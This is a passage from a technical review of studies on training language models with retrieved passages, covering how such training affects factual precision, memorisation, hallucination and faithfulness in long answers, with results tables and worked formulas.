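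But the gain may not extend to factual precision. A 20-word answer that matches the reference except for one wrong number, such as a tyre pressure, still gets an F1 of 0.95, while a correct answer in different words can score badly. Other researchers can't rerun the three private tests. The "long" answers are also only a few sentences, with a limit of 256 tokens.

The bottom two rows are almost identical, so developers can throw away the special retrieval parts after training and keep an ordinary 43-billion-parameter model that reads passages from its prompt. The benefit must therefore lie in the main model's weights, which Wang and colleagues had allowed to change during the extra training. They suggest that practice with retrieved neighbours made the model better at using whatever is in its input. They had also switched the encoder off during instruction tuning, so the model never practised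 following instructions with it, which may be why keeping it didn't help.

Other results fit this explanation. The version without the encoder gained 6.1 points on NarrativeQA and 5.0 on NewsQA, where the test supplies the relevant text, but only 0.2 on TriviaQA, where it had to rely on retrieved passages. It also did better than the control on three summarisation tests, where nothing is retrieved. The reported average gain on those tests is 16%, though most of it comes from one set of government reports, and the other two gains are below 5%.

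Both models wrote their answers with plain greedy decoding, so answer-time search is not a concern here. The study also shows that a model of this size can still benefit from retrieval in training. This is the best evidence so far that grounded training helps beyond putting passages in the prompt, but Wang and colleagues didn't check the answers for false claims.

### What five examples can replace

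RA-DIT adds retrieval during instruction tuning, a later stage that takes less compute. It puts a retrieved passage in front of each training prompt and computes the loss only on the answer. For most prompts, it retrieves several passages and makes a separate training example from each. Some of the passages are wrong or irrelevant, so the model also learns to rely on its existing knowledge when retrieval doesn't help.

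The developers also trained the retriever's query encoder to favour passages that made the right answer more probable, much as Atlas's developers had. This signal is probably just as weak for long answers.

Lin and colleagues report that RA-DIT had a higher average score over four tests than an untrained Llama 65B with retrieved passages. The gain was 4.0 points (8.9% in relative terms) when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 0.7 points (1.4%) when it contained five. On ELI5, RA-DIT raised the score from 19.1 to 21.2 without examples, and from 22.8 to 23.2 with five.

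Another experiment separated the effect of training with passages from that of ordinary instruction tuning on the same tasks. All three models used the same untuned retriever and ten passages per question. The scores are averages over six tests, none of which requires long answers.

| Llama 65B | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.3 | 56.6 |
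| Ordinary instruction tuning | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| Instruction tuning with retrieved passages | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, about half of the 6.7-point gain came from ordinary instruction tuning and half from adding passages to that tuning. With five examples, the model without any fine-tuning did best. Much of the training must have taught Llama what kind of answer the tests required, which five examples can also teach. The ordinary tuning included reading comprehension and summarisation, which also gave the model some practice with supplied text. The comparison may therefore slightly understate the value of such practice.

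This is a serious problem for claims about grounded training that rest on base models without examples. But InstructRetro's control had already learned to follow instructions, so the same explanation wouldn't easily account for the control's 4.4-point deficit. Lin and colleagues also found larger gains from their method for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama models.

### Training a newer model to stick to its passages

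*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* offers a more recent comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B, which already follows instructions. The researchers trained it to write answers that contain only claims it has been given:

1. They fine-tuned the model on prompts that came with a list of claims and an answer based on them.
2. They removed some of the claims at random and had the model write a new answer from the rest.
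3. They used DPO to make the model prefer the answer that matched its list. With the full list, that was the original answer. With the shortened list, it was the new one.

An answer that is fully supported by one list contains unsupported claims when paired with the other, so the model has to learn to check its input. The researchers tested the resulting model, PIC-LM, on ASQA, using claims extracted from five retrieved passages. The last column covers only questions whose passages contained at least one correct answer.

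| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness, all questions | Correctness, useful passages |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 30.9 | – |
| Passages | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Passages and context-aware decoding | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Passages and PIC-LM's training | 61.5 | 65.9 |

Passages added 21.6 points and training added 9.0. Context-aware decoding, which needs no training, gave 3.7 of those 9 points by reducing the influence of the model's prior knowledge. The researchers had no training-free substitute for the other 5.3 points. This is a larger benefit than Self-RAG's on the same kind of question, but the score doesn't penalise false claims, so longer answers could account for part of the benefit.

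Training a model to cite didn't have the same effect. SelfCite, another 8-billion-parameter model, was trained to attach citations to its answers but scored 52.2, about the same as untrained Llama. As with Self-RAG, the training improved citations without improving coverage.

The researchers also gave models claims without using a retriever and measured how closely the answers followed them. An answer got a perfect F1 if it included every claim and added no others. On biographies with about 50 claims each, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.4 before training and 94.1 afterwards. GPT-4o, which the researchers did not train for the task, scored 91.9. Across all six such tests, the trained 8B model averaged 91.0 and GPT-4o averaged 90.5.

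Training therefore brought a small model up to the level of a much more capable one. This is a good reason for developers who need a small or open model to train it, but a weaker reason to train a model that is already as good as GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data, which may include many answers written from passages. If so, the comparison is between two ways of training a model to write answers from passages.

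Even on this simple task, the best models, PIC-LM and GPT-4o, each gave perfect answers only 28% of the time. Both did worst on biographies that attribute one famous person's life to another, where the supplied claims contradict what the model has learned. GPT-4o scored 74.6 on these and PIC-LM scored 81.0, but a model that relies this heavily on its passages will also repeat their errors.

In two studies, training improved short answers from models that were also given evidence. *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 32% to 44% when it had seven passages for each question. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), training GPT-4.1-mini on 654 of its own successful attempts raised its score from 48.1% to 51.6%. Improving the evidence without training the model gave almost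 the same gain, 3.7 points.

### Recent models with and without search

Comparisons of OpenAI's GPT-5 with and without search show how much retrieval at answer time can still contribute. The OpenAI charts used earlier for the biography figures also cover two sets of LongFact prompts, one about concepts and one about objects such as people and places. The table shows the percentage of claims that were wrong, taken from OpenAI's separate charts for browsing off and browsing on.

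| Model and browsing | Concepts | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| o3, off | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| o3, on | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking, off | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| gpt-5-thinking, on | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Browsing removed about three quarters of each model's errors on the FActScore biographies, but only a quarter to a third of o3's errors on the LongFact sets. The biographies include many little-known people, whose details models are less likely to have memorized, so browsing helps more there than on common knowledge.

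On the biographies and both LongFact sets, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it, so access to search evidently doesn't make up for every difference between models. These charts don't show how much each model wrote, but OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* does for real ChatGPT conversations. In those conversations, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of o3's. The two models made a similar number of correct claims per response (7.2 and 7.7), so gpt-5-thinking didn't get its lower error rate simply by saying much less.

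With browsing on, the two models' error rates differ by more than Self-RAG's 3 points, but the charts don't separate the effect of training to browse from the effect of GPT-5's other training.

Search is especially important for citations. GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong when it had no internet access, even though it did better than GPT-4o, according to a *Nature* article excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*.

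Even with search, models make many more errors on harder questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by about half, from about 60% of cases to just over 30%. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate with search was also around 30%. A model with search can fail because it never finds the right page or because it misreports one it has found, and training it to use passages would help mainly with the second problem.

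## Whether grounded training helps when retrieval is switched off

A model trained with retrieved passages won't always have them. Searches fail, developers switch retrieval off to save time or money, and a long answer contains many sentences for which the model never searches. In these cases, the model must write from its weights, so it matters how grounded training has changed them.

Grounded training could leave either more or less knowledge in the weights. It could leave more because a sentence about a judge, for example, comes with passages about the same judge, and the model may learn from both. It could leave less because the model can predict a fact that appears in its input without memorising it. Finding out requires comparing a grounded model, with retrieval switched off, to a model trained on the same text without passages. Few researchers have made this comparison, and most of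 those who did tested only short answers.

### How a passage reduces the pressure to memorise

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has score s and probability p, the loss is

loss = −log p = −s + log Σ exp(s′)

where the sum runs over the scores s′ of all the tokens. The gradient of the loss with respect to s is

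−1 + exp(s) / Σ exp(s′) = p − 1

Training raises the correct token's score in proportion to this gradient. Suppose the next token is the year a judge was appointed. The model doesn't know the year, but a passage that states it raises the correct token's probability from 0.05 to 0.90.

| | Probability of the year | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.95 |
| With the passage | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.10 |

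With the passage in context, the training signal is about a tenth as strong. Part of it probably teaches the model to copy more reliably, which doesn't help it remember the judge.

The total effect depends on whether the passage counts towards the loss. Self-RAG's training masks passages out, so the model gets only the weak push from the answer. If the passage counts, the model gets a push of 0.95 when the year first appears in the passage and 0.10 when it appears again in the answer, for a total of 1.05. That is less than the 1.90 it would have got if the two texts had been far apart in training and it had forgotten the first before reaching the second. But it is more than the 0.95 it would have got without ever seeing the passage, which may also teach it other facts. Either expectation can therefore be right, depending on what the model would otherwise have been trained on.

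### Toolformer with its calls disabled

Schick and colleagues made this comparison with Toolformer. They disabled its calls by setting to zero the probability of the marker that opens a call, then tested it against GPT-J fine-tuned on web pages without calls. Like T-REx, the SQuAD and Google-RE sets in the table contain statements with a missing fact. TempLAMA contains statements whose answers change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for.

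| Test | GPT-J fine-tuned without calls | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer, calls enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 19.2 | 22.1 | 33.8 |
| Google-RE | 5.6 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| T-REx | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 |
| WebQuestions | 18.4 | 18.9 | 26.3 |
| Natural Questions | 12.2 | 12.6 | 17.7 |
| TriviaQA | 45.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| TempLAMA | 12.9 | 12.7 | 16.3 |

With calls disabled, Toolformer did slightly better than the control on six of the seven tests, and its average over all seven was 1.0 point higher. Enabling the calls added another 7.7 points on average. Training with search calls evidently didn't reduce the model's knowledge, but nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the calls were disabled.

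Even the one-point gain may not come from learning to make calls. The software discarded every page where no call passed the filter, so Toolformer trained only on pages where outside information helped to predict the text. Those pages may well contain more facts than average. Schick and colleagues also describe an ordinary prediction loss on the annotated pages and mention no mask for the results of calls. If the loss included them, Toolformer also learned to predict Wikipedia snippets and answers from Atlas, which the control never saw.

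Training with a calculator seems to have improved Toolformer's arithmetic even when the calculator was switched off. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, Toolformer scored 14.8 without its calculator, while the control scored 9.6. Schick and colleagues suspect that the many worked calculations in the training data made the model better at maths. Facts don't generalise the way arithmetic does, so one would expect smaller gains on the factual tests.

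GPT-J had already learned its facts during pretraining, and a short round of fine-tuning gave it little opportunity to gain or lose many. With calls disabled, Toolformer had the same perplexity as the control, 10.3 on Wikipedia text and 10.5 on web pages. The tests covered only short answers, so we can't tell from them whether a biography written without calls would contain more or fewer errors.

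### Pretraining on related documents

If passages reduce the pressure to memorise, the effect should be easier to see in pretraining, when the model learns most of its facts. Ordinary pretraining fills each input window with documents that have nothing to do with one another. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Pretraining*, changed only the order of the documents, so that related ones share a window:

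1. A retriever finds the ten most similar documents for each of 235 million web documents, and the software removes near-duplicates.
2. The software links similar documents and looks for a path that visits every document once, moving between similar ones where it can. It starts from a document with few links and keeps going to the most similar neighbour it hasn't visited. When it gets stuck, it jumps to another document with few links.
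3. It cuts the path into windows of 8,192 tokens.

The model trains on each document once, as in random-order training, so any difference comes from which other documents share its window. Shi and colleagues also trained a nearest-neighbour version, which groups each document with its best matches even if some documents then appear many times. All versions trained for the same number of steps. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, with ten Wikipedia passages in the open-book tests.

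| Documents in the window | Natural Questions, closed-book | Natural Questions, open-book | TriviaQA, closed-book | TriviaQA, open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.0 | 28.5 | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| Nearest neighbours, with repeats | 13.5 | 20.1 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Related, each used once | 17.0 | 32.2 | 48.0 | 51.6 |

Using related documents raised the open-book average from 38.3 to 41.9, a relative gain of 9%. The closed-book score stayed the same on Natural Questions and fell by 1.3 points on TriviaQA. Shi and colleagues think the model probably memorises less. Its training loss was lower throughout, as one would expect if earlier documents in the window made some later tokens easier to predict, and a lower loss means weaker gradients. But a small drop on one of two tests is weak evidence that the model memorised less.

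The nearest-neighbour version lost much more closed-book accuracy, 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 9.1 on TriviaQA. Shi and colleagues attribute this to repeated documents, because a model that trains on popular documents many times sees fewer different ones in the same number of steps. This repetition is a separate way for grounded training to reduce a model's stored knowledge. REALM and similar systems can also retrieve the same passage for many training texts, but they handle passages differently, so the result doesn't show that they lose as much accuracy.

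Learning to use the input clearly helps a model when the input contains evidence, but this benefit doesn't extend to a model that has no passages to follow. Shi and colleagues tested the models on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, where the prompt conflicts with what a model has memorised and the right answer follows the prompt. Training on related documents raised scores from 39.6 to 45.8 on NQ-Swap and from 48.4 to 56.2 on MemoTrap.

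A later paper, *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), found a small closed-book gain instead. It tested models trained on shorter context windows, filled in several ways, on the same two sets of questions.

| Documents in the window | Natural Questions, closed-book | TriviaQA, closed-book | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.2 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| Related, found with BM25 | 7.1 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
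| Several, but the model can attend only to the current one | 7.2 | 16.0 | 11.6 |

Related documents beat random ones by a point, but hiding the other documents did at least as well. Random documents seem to interfere with learning, so related documents may look better partly because they interfere less. The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. In both studies, which used only short questions, related documents changed closed-book accuracy by about a point at most, provided the model didn't see the same ones repeatedly.

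### Models that depend on retrieval by design

The LMLM is a harsher test of the gradient argument because its masked loss is meant to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start of training, whereas GPT-J had memorised facts beforehand. Zhao and colleagues disabled the database and compared each LMLM with the standard model of the same size.

| Architecture and size | FActScore, standard | FActScore, LMLM without database | T-REx, standard | T-REx, LMLM without database |
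|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 10.7 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2, 176 million | 10.1 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 14.4 | 10.4 | 44.9 | 36.4 |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 14.0 | 12.8 | 52.0 | 38.5 |

On T-REx, every LMLM scored 8.5 to 13.5 points lower than its standard counterpart. These models had clearly memorized fewer facts, as Zhao and colleagues intended. In a separate experiment on the TOFU benchmark's invented authors, the loss on the facts fell quickly with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed high throughout training with the mask.

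The biographies are the more relevant test because they are long answers, but they show no consistent loss. Two of the LMLMs scored higher than the standard models and two scored lower, and on average they were level. Zhao and colleagues emphasise how far the scores fell from those with the database, which were between 20.6 and 31.9. The comparison with standard models is less informative, because those models got so little right that the LMLMs could hardly score much lower. A biography can earn a few supported claims by calling its subject an American actor, even if the model knows nothing about the person. A clearer answer would require larger models that know a fair amount about the people they describe.

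The evidence from Self-RAG is weaker. The paper also tests its model with retrieval switched off, but only on PopQA and PubHealth, not on the long answers of ASQA. Less frequent retrieval reduced accuracy more on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, than on PubHealth, where the model only labels claims true or false. The paper gives no closed-book scores for the control model fine-tuned on the same prompts and answers. The drop on PopQA therefore shows that Self-RAG depends on its passages, but not whether its training left more or less knowledge in the weights.

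The version of InstructRetro without its encoder was not closed-book, because it still had passages in its prompt. Its gains are therefore evidence about how well it reads passages rather than how well it answers from memory.

Reinforcement learning with search could also change what a model writes from memory, but the earlier results for DR Tulu and RioRAG come from models that had search results or passages available. GPT-5 did better than o3 with browsing disabled, but OpenAI had also trained it to be more accurate from memory, so training with search may not be the cause.

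### Training a closed-book model on answers written with retrieval

A developer can also use retrieval only to produce training data. One model writes accurate answers with passages in its prompt, and another model learns to give the same answers without the passages. This seems like an easy way to pass on the benefits of retrieval, because the closed-book model trains on answers that are more accurate than those it could write itself.

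Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that grounded training made biographies less accurate. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved passages. They then trained copies of the model on these texts, some by ordinary fine-tuning and others by DPO, and tested them on the 183 people from the original FActScore experiment. Only the model in the second row below had passages when it was tested.

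| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| No fine-tuning, with passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO between biographies from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO that prefers biographies written with passages to those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

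With ordinary fine-tuning, the better training texts lowered the score by 2.2 points. The model made about two more false claims per biography and no more correct ones. With DPO, the model that learned to prefer texts written with passages scored 18.1 points below the one that learned from its own best and worst attempts, and it made almost three false claims for every correct one.

Lin and colleagues think the likely cause is that the passages supplied facts Llama hadn't learned. A biography written with passages might give the year in which a little-known actor made her first film. Llama can't learn every such date from one example, but it can learn that a good biography includes one, and then make up a date for the next actor. The claim counts fit this explanation. The texts written with passages averaged 34.5 claims, compared with 36.4 for those written from memory, yet the model trained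 by DPO to prefer them made 47.6 claims per biography.

The experiment doesn't prove that unfamiliar facts were responsible, because texts written with passages may also differ in style, and DPO can amplify any difference between the preferred and rejected texts. A stricter test would have included biographies written with passages but limited to facts the model already knew. If training on those had done no harm, style could be ruled out.

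Text written by people can cause the same problem, since people also know things the model doesn't. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Llama 2 70B on human answers to 3,200 general prompts, it scored 44.7 on biographies, compared with 48.5 when they used the model's own answers. Using the model's answers for prompts that call for facts and human answers for the rest raised the score to 49.5, and the model followed instructions just as well. Part of the improvement came from saying less, since correct claims per biography fell from 21.1 with human answers alone to 19.9 with the mix, but false claims fell much further, from 26.8 to 19.5.

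The benefit appeared on only some kinds of prompts. On 241 factual prompts from a general test of instruction following, the mixed version scored 41.4, while the version trained on human answers scored 38.6. On FAVA, another set of prompts that call for knowledge, the two scored about the same, at 54.2 and 54.4 respectively.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the explanation more directly, though only on short questions. They worked out which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, already knew. For each question, they used ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets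 of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared a model stopped early, when accuracy on held-out questions was highest, with one trained for 50 passes over the data, which had learned every example. The last two columns cover test questions that the original model had always answered correctly with its most probable answer.

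| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All questions, stopping early | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopping early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Natural mixture, about 36% unknown | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

When the model was trained for all 50 passes only on facts it didn't know, it gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. The facts in the test weren't in the training data, so the model hadn't just replaced old answers with new ones. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that it had learned to give answers that aren't based on what it knows.

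They summarised the effect with a linear formula fitted to all their runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, and U is the number of unknown examples it has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Suppose half of the examples are unknown. If the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6. Once it has also learned the unknown ones, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4, slightly lower than if it had learned none of the examples. The pattern also held for kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can make it worse at naming a company's founder.

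Stopping training early prevented most of the damage. Removing the unknown facts from the data then made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them by that point. This may be why ordinary fine-tuning in the *FLAME* experiment lowered the score by only about two points, though Lin and colleagues didn't sort their training claims by whether they were new to Llama.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were unknown. After 50 passes over the data, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. With the original answers in the data, it answered every question and got 38.8% right. The replacement therefore made the model's answers more accurate, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell slightly, to about 34%. The equivalent in a long answer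 would be to leave out doubtful claims, which raises factual precision and lowers coverage.

Later work broadly supports this and adds detail about the cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) recounts a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those responses contained confident details, the model's will too. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that newly learned answers also become more probable in contexts where they don't belong. *Gradual Learning* (2024) concludes from a review of related work that models struggle both to learn new facts after pretraining and to use them. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied the same lesson to Llama 3 by keeping its instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had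 learned in pretraining.

Most of this research uses closed-book questions with short answers, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. They point out that filtering unknown facts out of long answers would require a new way to check what a model knows, because a biography has no single right answer to compare with the model's samples. *FLAME* uses long answers but does not check what the model knows.

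### Why the passages should stay in the training input

Neither result implies that training with passages teaches a model to make things up. Self-RAG also trained on answers full of facts that Llama 2 probably didn't know, but most of those facts were in the accompanying passages. When a passage raises the probability of a date to 0.90, training hardly pushes the model to produce the date from memory. Without the passage, the probability falls back to 0.05, and training on the same answer pushes the model hard towards a claim it can't support. The weak gradient that limits memorisation could therefore also protect the model from learning to guess. This remains an inference, because none of these studies compared closed-book results after training on the same long answers with and without their passages.

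If it is right, a developer shouldn't train a closed-book model on data from a grounded system with the passages removed. The same problem can arise by accident when the retriever fails to find the evidence behind an answer but the answer stays in the training data. Self-RAG's reflection tokens at least mark such cases. It seems safer to train a model that will have to write without retrieval on its own answers, favouring the more accurate ones, as *FLAME* did for the best closed-book model in its biography experiment.

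## Whether sentences supported by passages make a long answer true

Grounded training teaches a model to write what its passages support. Readers want an answer that is true and covers the subject, and support guarantees neither. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and passages support 18 of them, but two of those passages are wrong. One of the two unsupported claims is true.

| | True | False | Total |
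|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by a passage | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Not supported | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 20 |

Support is 90%, but factual precision is 85%. In general,

precision = s × t + (1 − s) × u

where s is the share of claims with support, t the share of supported claims that are true, and u the share of unsupported claims that are true. If training removed both unsupported claims, support would rise to 100% but precision only to 16/18, or 89%, because two passages would still be wrong. The answer would also lose a true claim, so its F1@K with K = 20 would slip from 0.85 to 0.84.

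### When a model writes beyond its passages

Retrieval may find nothing on some subtopics of a long answer, and the model can then leave a gap or fill it from memory. In *ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, received five Wikipedia documents for each RAGChecker question. The documents supported 32.2% of its claims. Another 6.6% were correct claims from memory, and 51.4% were hallucinations, which the paper defines as claims that are unsupported or incorrect given the documents.

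These categories add up to only 90%, so they don't fit together perfectly. But hallucinations outnumbered correct claims from memory by almost eight to one, so this model would usually have done better to leave out claims its passages didn't support. The advice would be different for gpt-5-thinking, because it got fewer than 4% of its biography claims wrong without browsing, and most of what it adds from memory is probably true.

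A model can also stray from passages that contain everything it needs. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) traced this to particular attention heads. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens influence the next one, and some, called retrieval heads, copy text from the input. Disabling the 100 strongest of these in the chat version of Llama 2 7B cut the share of supported statements from 80.1% to 35.6%. Disabling other heads at random made no significant difference.

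The damaged model's mistakes resembled its ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues classified 40% of the ordinary errors as fabricated, 48% as incomplete and 12% as inconsistent, compared with 36%, 50% and 14% when the heads were off. This gave them a supply of realistic bad answers for their training method, RHIO:

1. They disable the retrieval heads and have the model answer the training questions, which pairs each faithful answer with an unfaithful one.
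2. They fine-tune the intact model on both. One special marker introduces faithful answers and another introduces unfaithful ones.
3. At answer time, the model scores every possible next token twice, once after each marker, and the software combines the scores:

score = 1.2 × score after the faithful marker − 0.2 × score after the unfaithful marker

Suppose the year in a passage scores 2.0 after the faithful marker and 1.0 after the unfaithful one, and a guessed year scores 1.8 after the faithful marker and 2.5 after the unfaithful one. The combined scores are 2.20 for the year in the passage and 1.66 for the guess. If these were the only two options, the probability of the year in the passage would rise from 0.55 to 0.63.

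Huang and colleagues tested RHIO on five sets of questions whose passages contained enough information to answer them. Software checked each statement against the passages. On one set, ELI5-WebGPT, they also measured claim recall, the share of claims from a human-written answer that the model's answer included.

| Llama 2 | Support, 7B | Support, 13B | Claim recall, 7B | Claim recall, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
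| Fine-tuned on faithful answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 | 47.9 | 47.7 |
| Trained with both markers, ordinary decoding | 80.0 | 80.4 | 43.1 | 48.1 |
| Full RHIO | 82.4 | 83.8 | 42.1 | 42.8 |

The paper reports relative gains in support over plain fine-tuning of 12.84% for the 7B model and 12.59% for the 13B model, or 9.4 points each. The 7B model matched GPT-4o's score of 82.3, and the 13B model beat it by 1.4 points. These gains depended heavily on training with realistic bad answers. When Huang and colleagues instead made bad answers by swapping names in good ones, the 7B model scored only 73.4, barely better than without any bad answers.

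RHIO is trained and evaluated as if the passages were correct, so its gains are in how well the passages support its answers, and a false claim copied from a bad passage would count as supported.

### What a cautious model leaves out

A model that has learned to avoid unsupported sentences may omit things that readers need. RHIO lowered claim recall by 5 to 6 points on ELI5-WebGPT. In the 13B model, training with both markers added 6 points of support without reducing recall. The special decoding added another 3.4 points across the five sets but caused the entire loss in recall. In the 7B model, most of the loss came from the training. GPT-4o had nearly the same support as the 7B model and a claim recall of 59.0.

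Human ratings of completeness differed somewhat from the claim recall results. Annotators rated 200 answers from selected systems on a five-point scale for how much of the relevant information in the passages each answer included. RHIO-13B averaged 3.8, plain fine-tuning 3.2 and GPT-4o 4.2. The annotators compared answers with the passages, whereas claim recall compares them with a human answer, so RHIO may have included more from its passages but less of what a person would choose to explain. GPT-4o covered more than RHIO on both measures, with about the same level of support.

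### Stating exactly the claims supplied

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* measures additions and omissions together. Software extracts the claims in an answer and looks for claims with the same meaning in the list that the model received:

- precision = answer claims found in the list / all answer claims
- recall = listed claims found in the answer / all listed claims

In the full version of the task, the answer must include every listed claim and is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Leaving out difficult claims lowers this score, so a model can't do well just by writing less. In the partial version, the model selects the relevant claims and is scored only on precision, so a short answer has an advantage.

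PIC-LM averaged 93.3% precision on the two partial tasks, compared with 73.6% for Llama 3.1 8B before training and 90.2% for GPT-4o. But only 52.9% of its answers were free of unsupported claims, compared with 67.7% of GPT-4o's. The DPO stage of PIC-LM's training raised its average precision but lowered the share of answers free of unsupported claims from 57.8% to 52.9%.

A model could get a perfect score by copying out the list, which would make a poor answer. Training therefore has to preserve usefulness as well. As described earlier, the DPO stage pairs an original answer with one written from a shortened list. To decide which answer to prefer, the researchers used a reference model to compute

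d = logistic(average log-probability of the original's last tokens − the same average for the shortened answer)

The logistic function converts the difference to a number d between 0 and 1. With averages of −1.2 and −1.5, for example, the difference is 0.3 and d is 0.57. The reference model is given only the instruction, so its probabilities roughly measure how well each answer fits the request. If d exceeds a threshold, the original answer with the full list is the preferred output in training. Otherwise, the shortened answer with the shortened list is preferred.

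This seems to have worked. On a five-point scale for following instructions, an automatic judge gave PIC-LM 3.92, untrained Llama 3.75 and a bare copy of the list 2.01.

The paper's two headline gains are also relative. The 17.1% gain with retrieval is the rise in ASQA recall from 52.5 to 61.5 described earlier. The 30.5% gain in precision comes from requests such as naming politicians born in a particular city, and it involves no retrieval:

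1. Llama 3.3 70B drafts an answer and writes questions to verify it.
2. It answers each question several times, and a majority vote decides which claims to keep.
3. A second model writes the final answer from those claims.

The researchers then checked the final claims with Google Search.

| Model writing the final answer | Factual precision |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the verified claims | 19.4 |
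| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7 |
| PIC-LM 8B | 86.0 |

Verified claims added 46.5 points, and PIC-LM's training added another 20.1. However, Ministral 8B, which had no such training, came within 2.3 points of PIC-LM, and each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. The training fixed a weakness in Llama 3.1 8B that some other models of its size don't have. The results don't include recall, so they don't show how many correct names each model left out.

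### When passages are wrong or disagree

Following the input more closely becomes harmful when the input is false. In the mixed-up biographies described earlier, one prompt asks about Oscar Wilde but supplies facts from the life of the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Training raised Llama's F1 on these biographies from 23.7 to 81.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0 because it consistently refused to write the false statements. On a test of truth, Claude would score higher than Llama. The researchers acknowledge that letting supplied information override everything the model knows is an extreme position that won't suit every use.

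More often, some passages are right and others wrong. Niu and colleagues try to settle such conflicts before the writing starts. Their system, ArbGraph, requires no training of the model that writes:

1. A language model splits the passages into claims. The software merges claims that mean the same thing, so that repetition doesn't pass for independent evidence, and drops those unrelated to the question.
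2. A model labels pairs of similar claims as supporting each other, contradicting each other or neither.
3. Each claim has a credibility p between 0 and 1. In every round, the system selects the three conflicts with the highest intensity, (pᵢ + pⱼ) / (1 + |pᵢ − pⱼ|). This favours pairs in which both claims look credible and neither is clearly ahead.
4. A model reads each pair along with the claims that support either side. It picks a winner, or makes no decision if the evidence is too thin. The winner's log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], rise by 0.8 and the loser's fall by 0.8.
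5. Claims with a credibility of at least 0.3 go to the writer.

A claim that starts at 0.5 drops to 0.31 after one loss, which is just high enough to stay in, so one mistaken decision doesn't necessarily eliminate a true claim. A second loss lowers it to 0.17 and removes it.

In one example, the question is how the United States is related to the East Asia Summit. One document states that the country joined in 2011, another that President Trump skipped a meeting in 2017, and a third is about the Emergency Alert System, which has the same initials. With plain retrieval, the model answered that the United States wasn't a member. ArbGraph removed the claim about the alert system, distinguished membership from attendance and gave the right answer. The two remaining claims never contradicted each other, so part of the task is recognising which conflicts are real.

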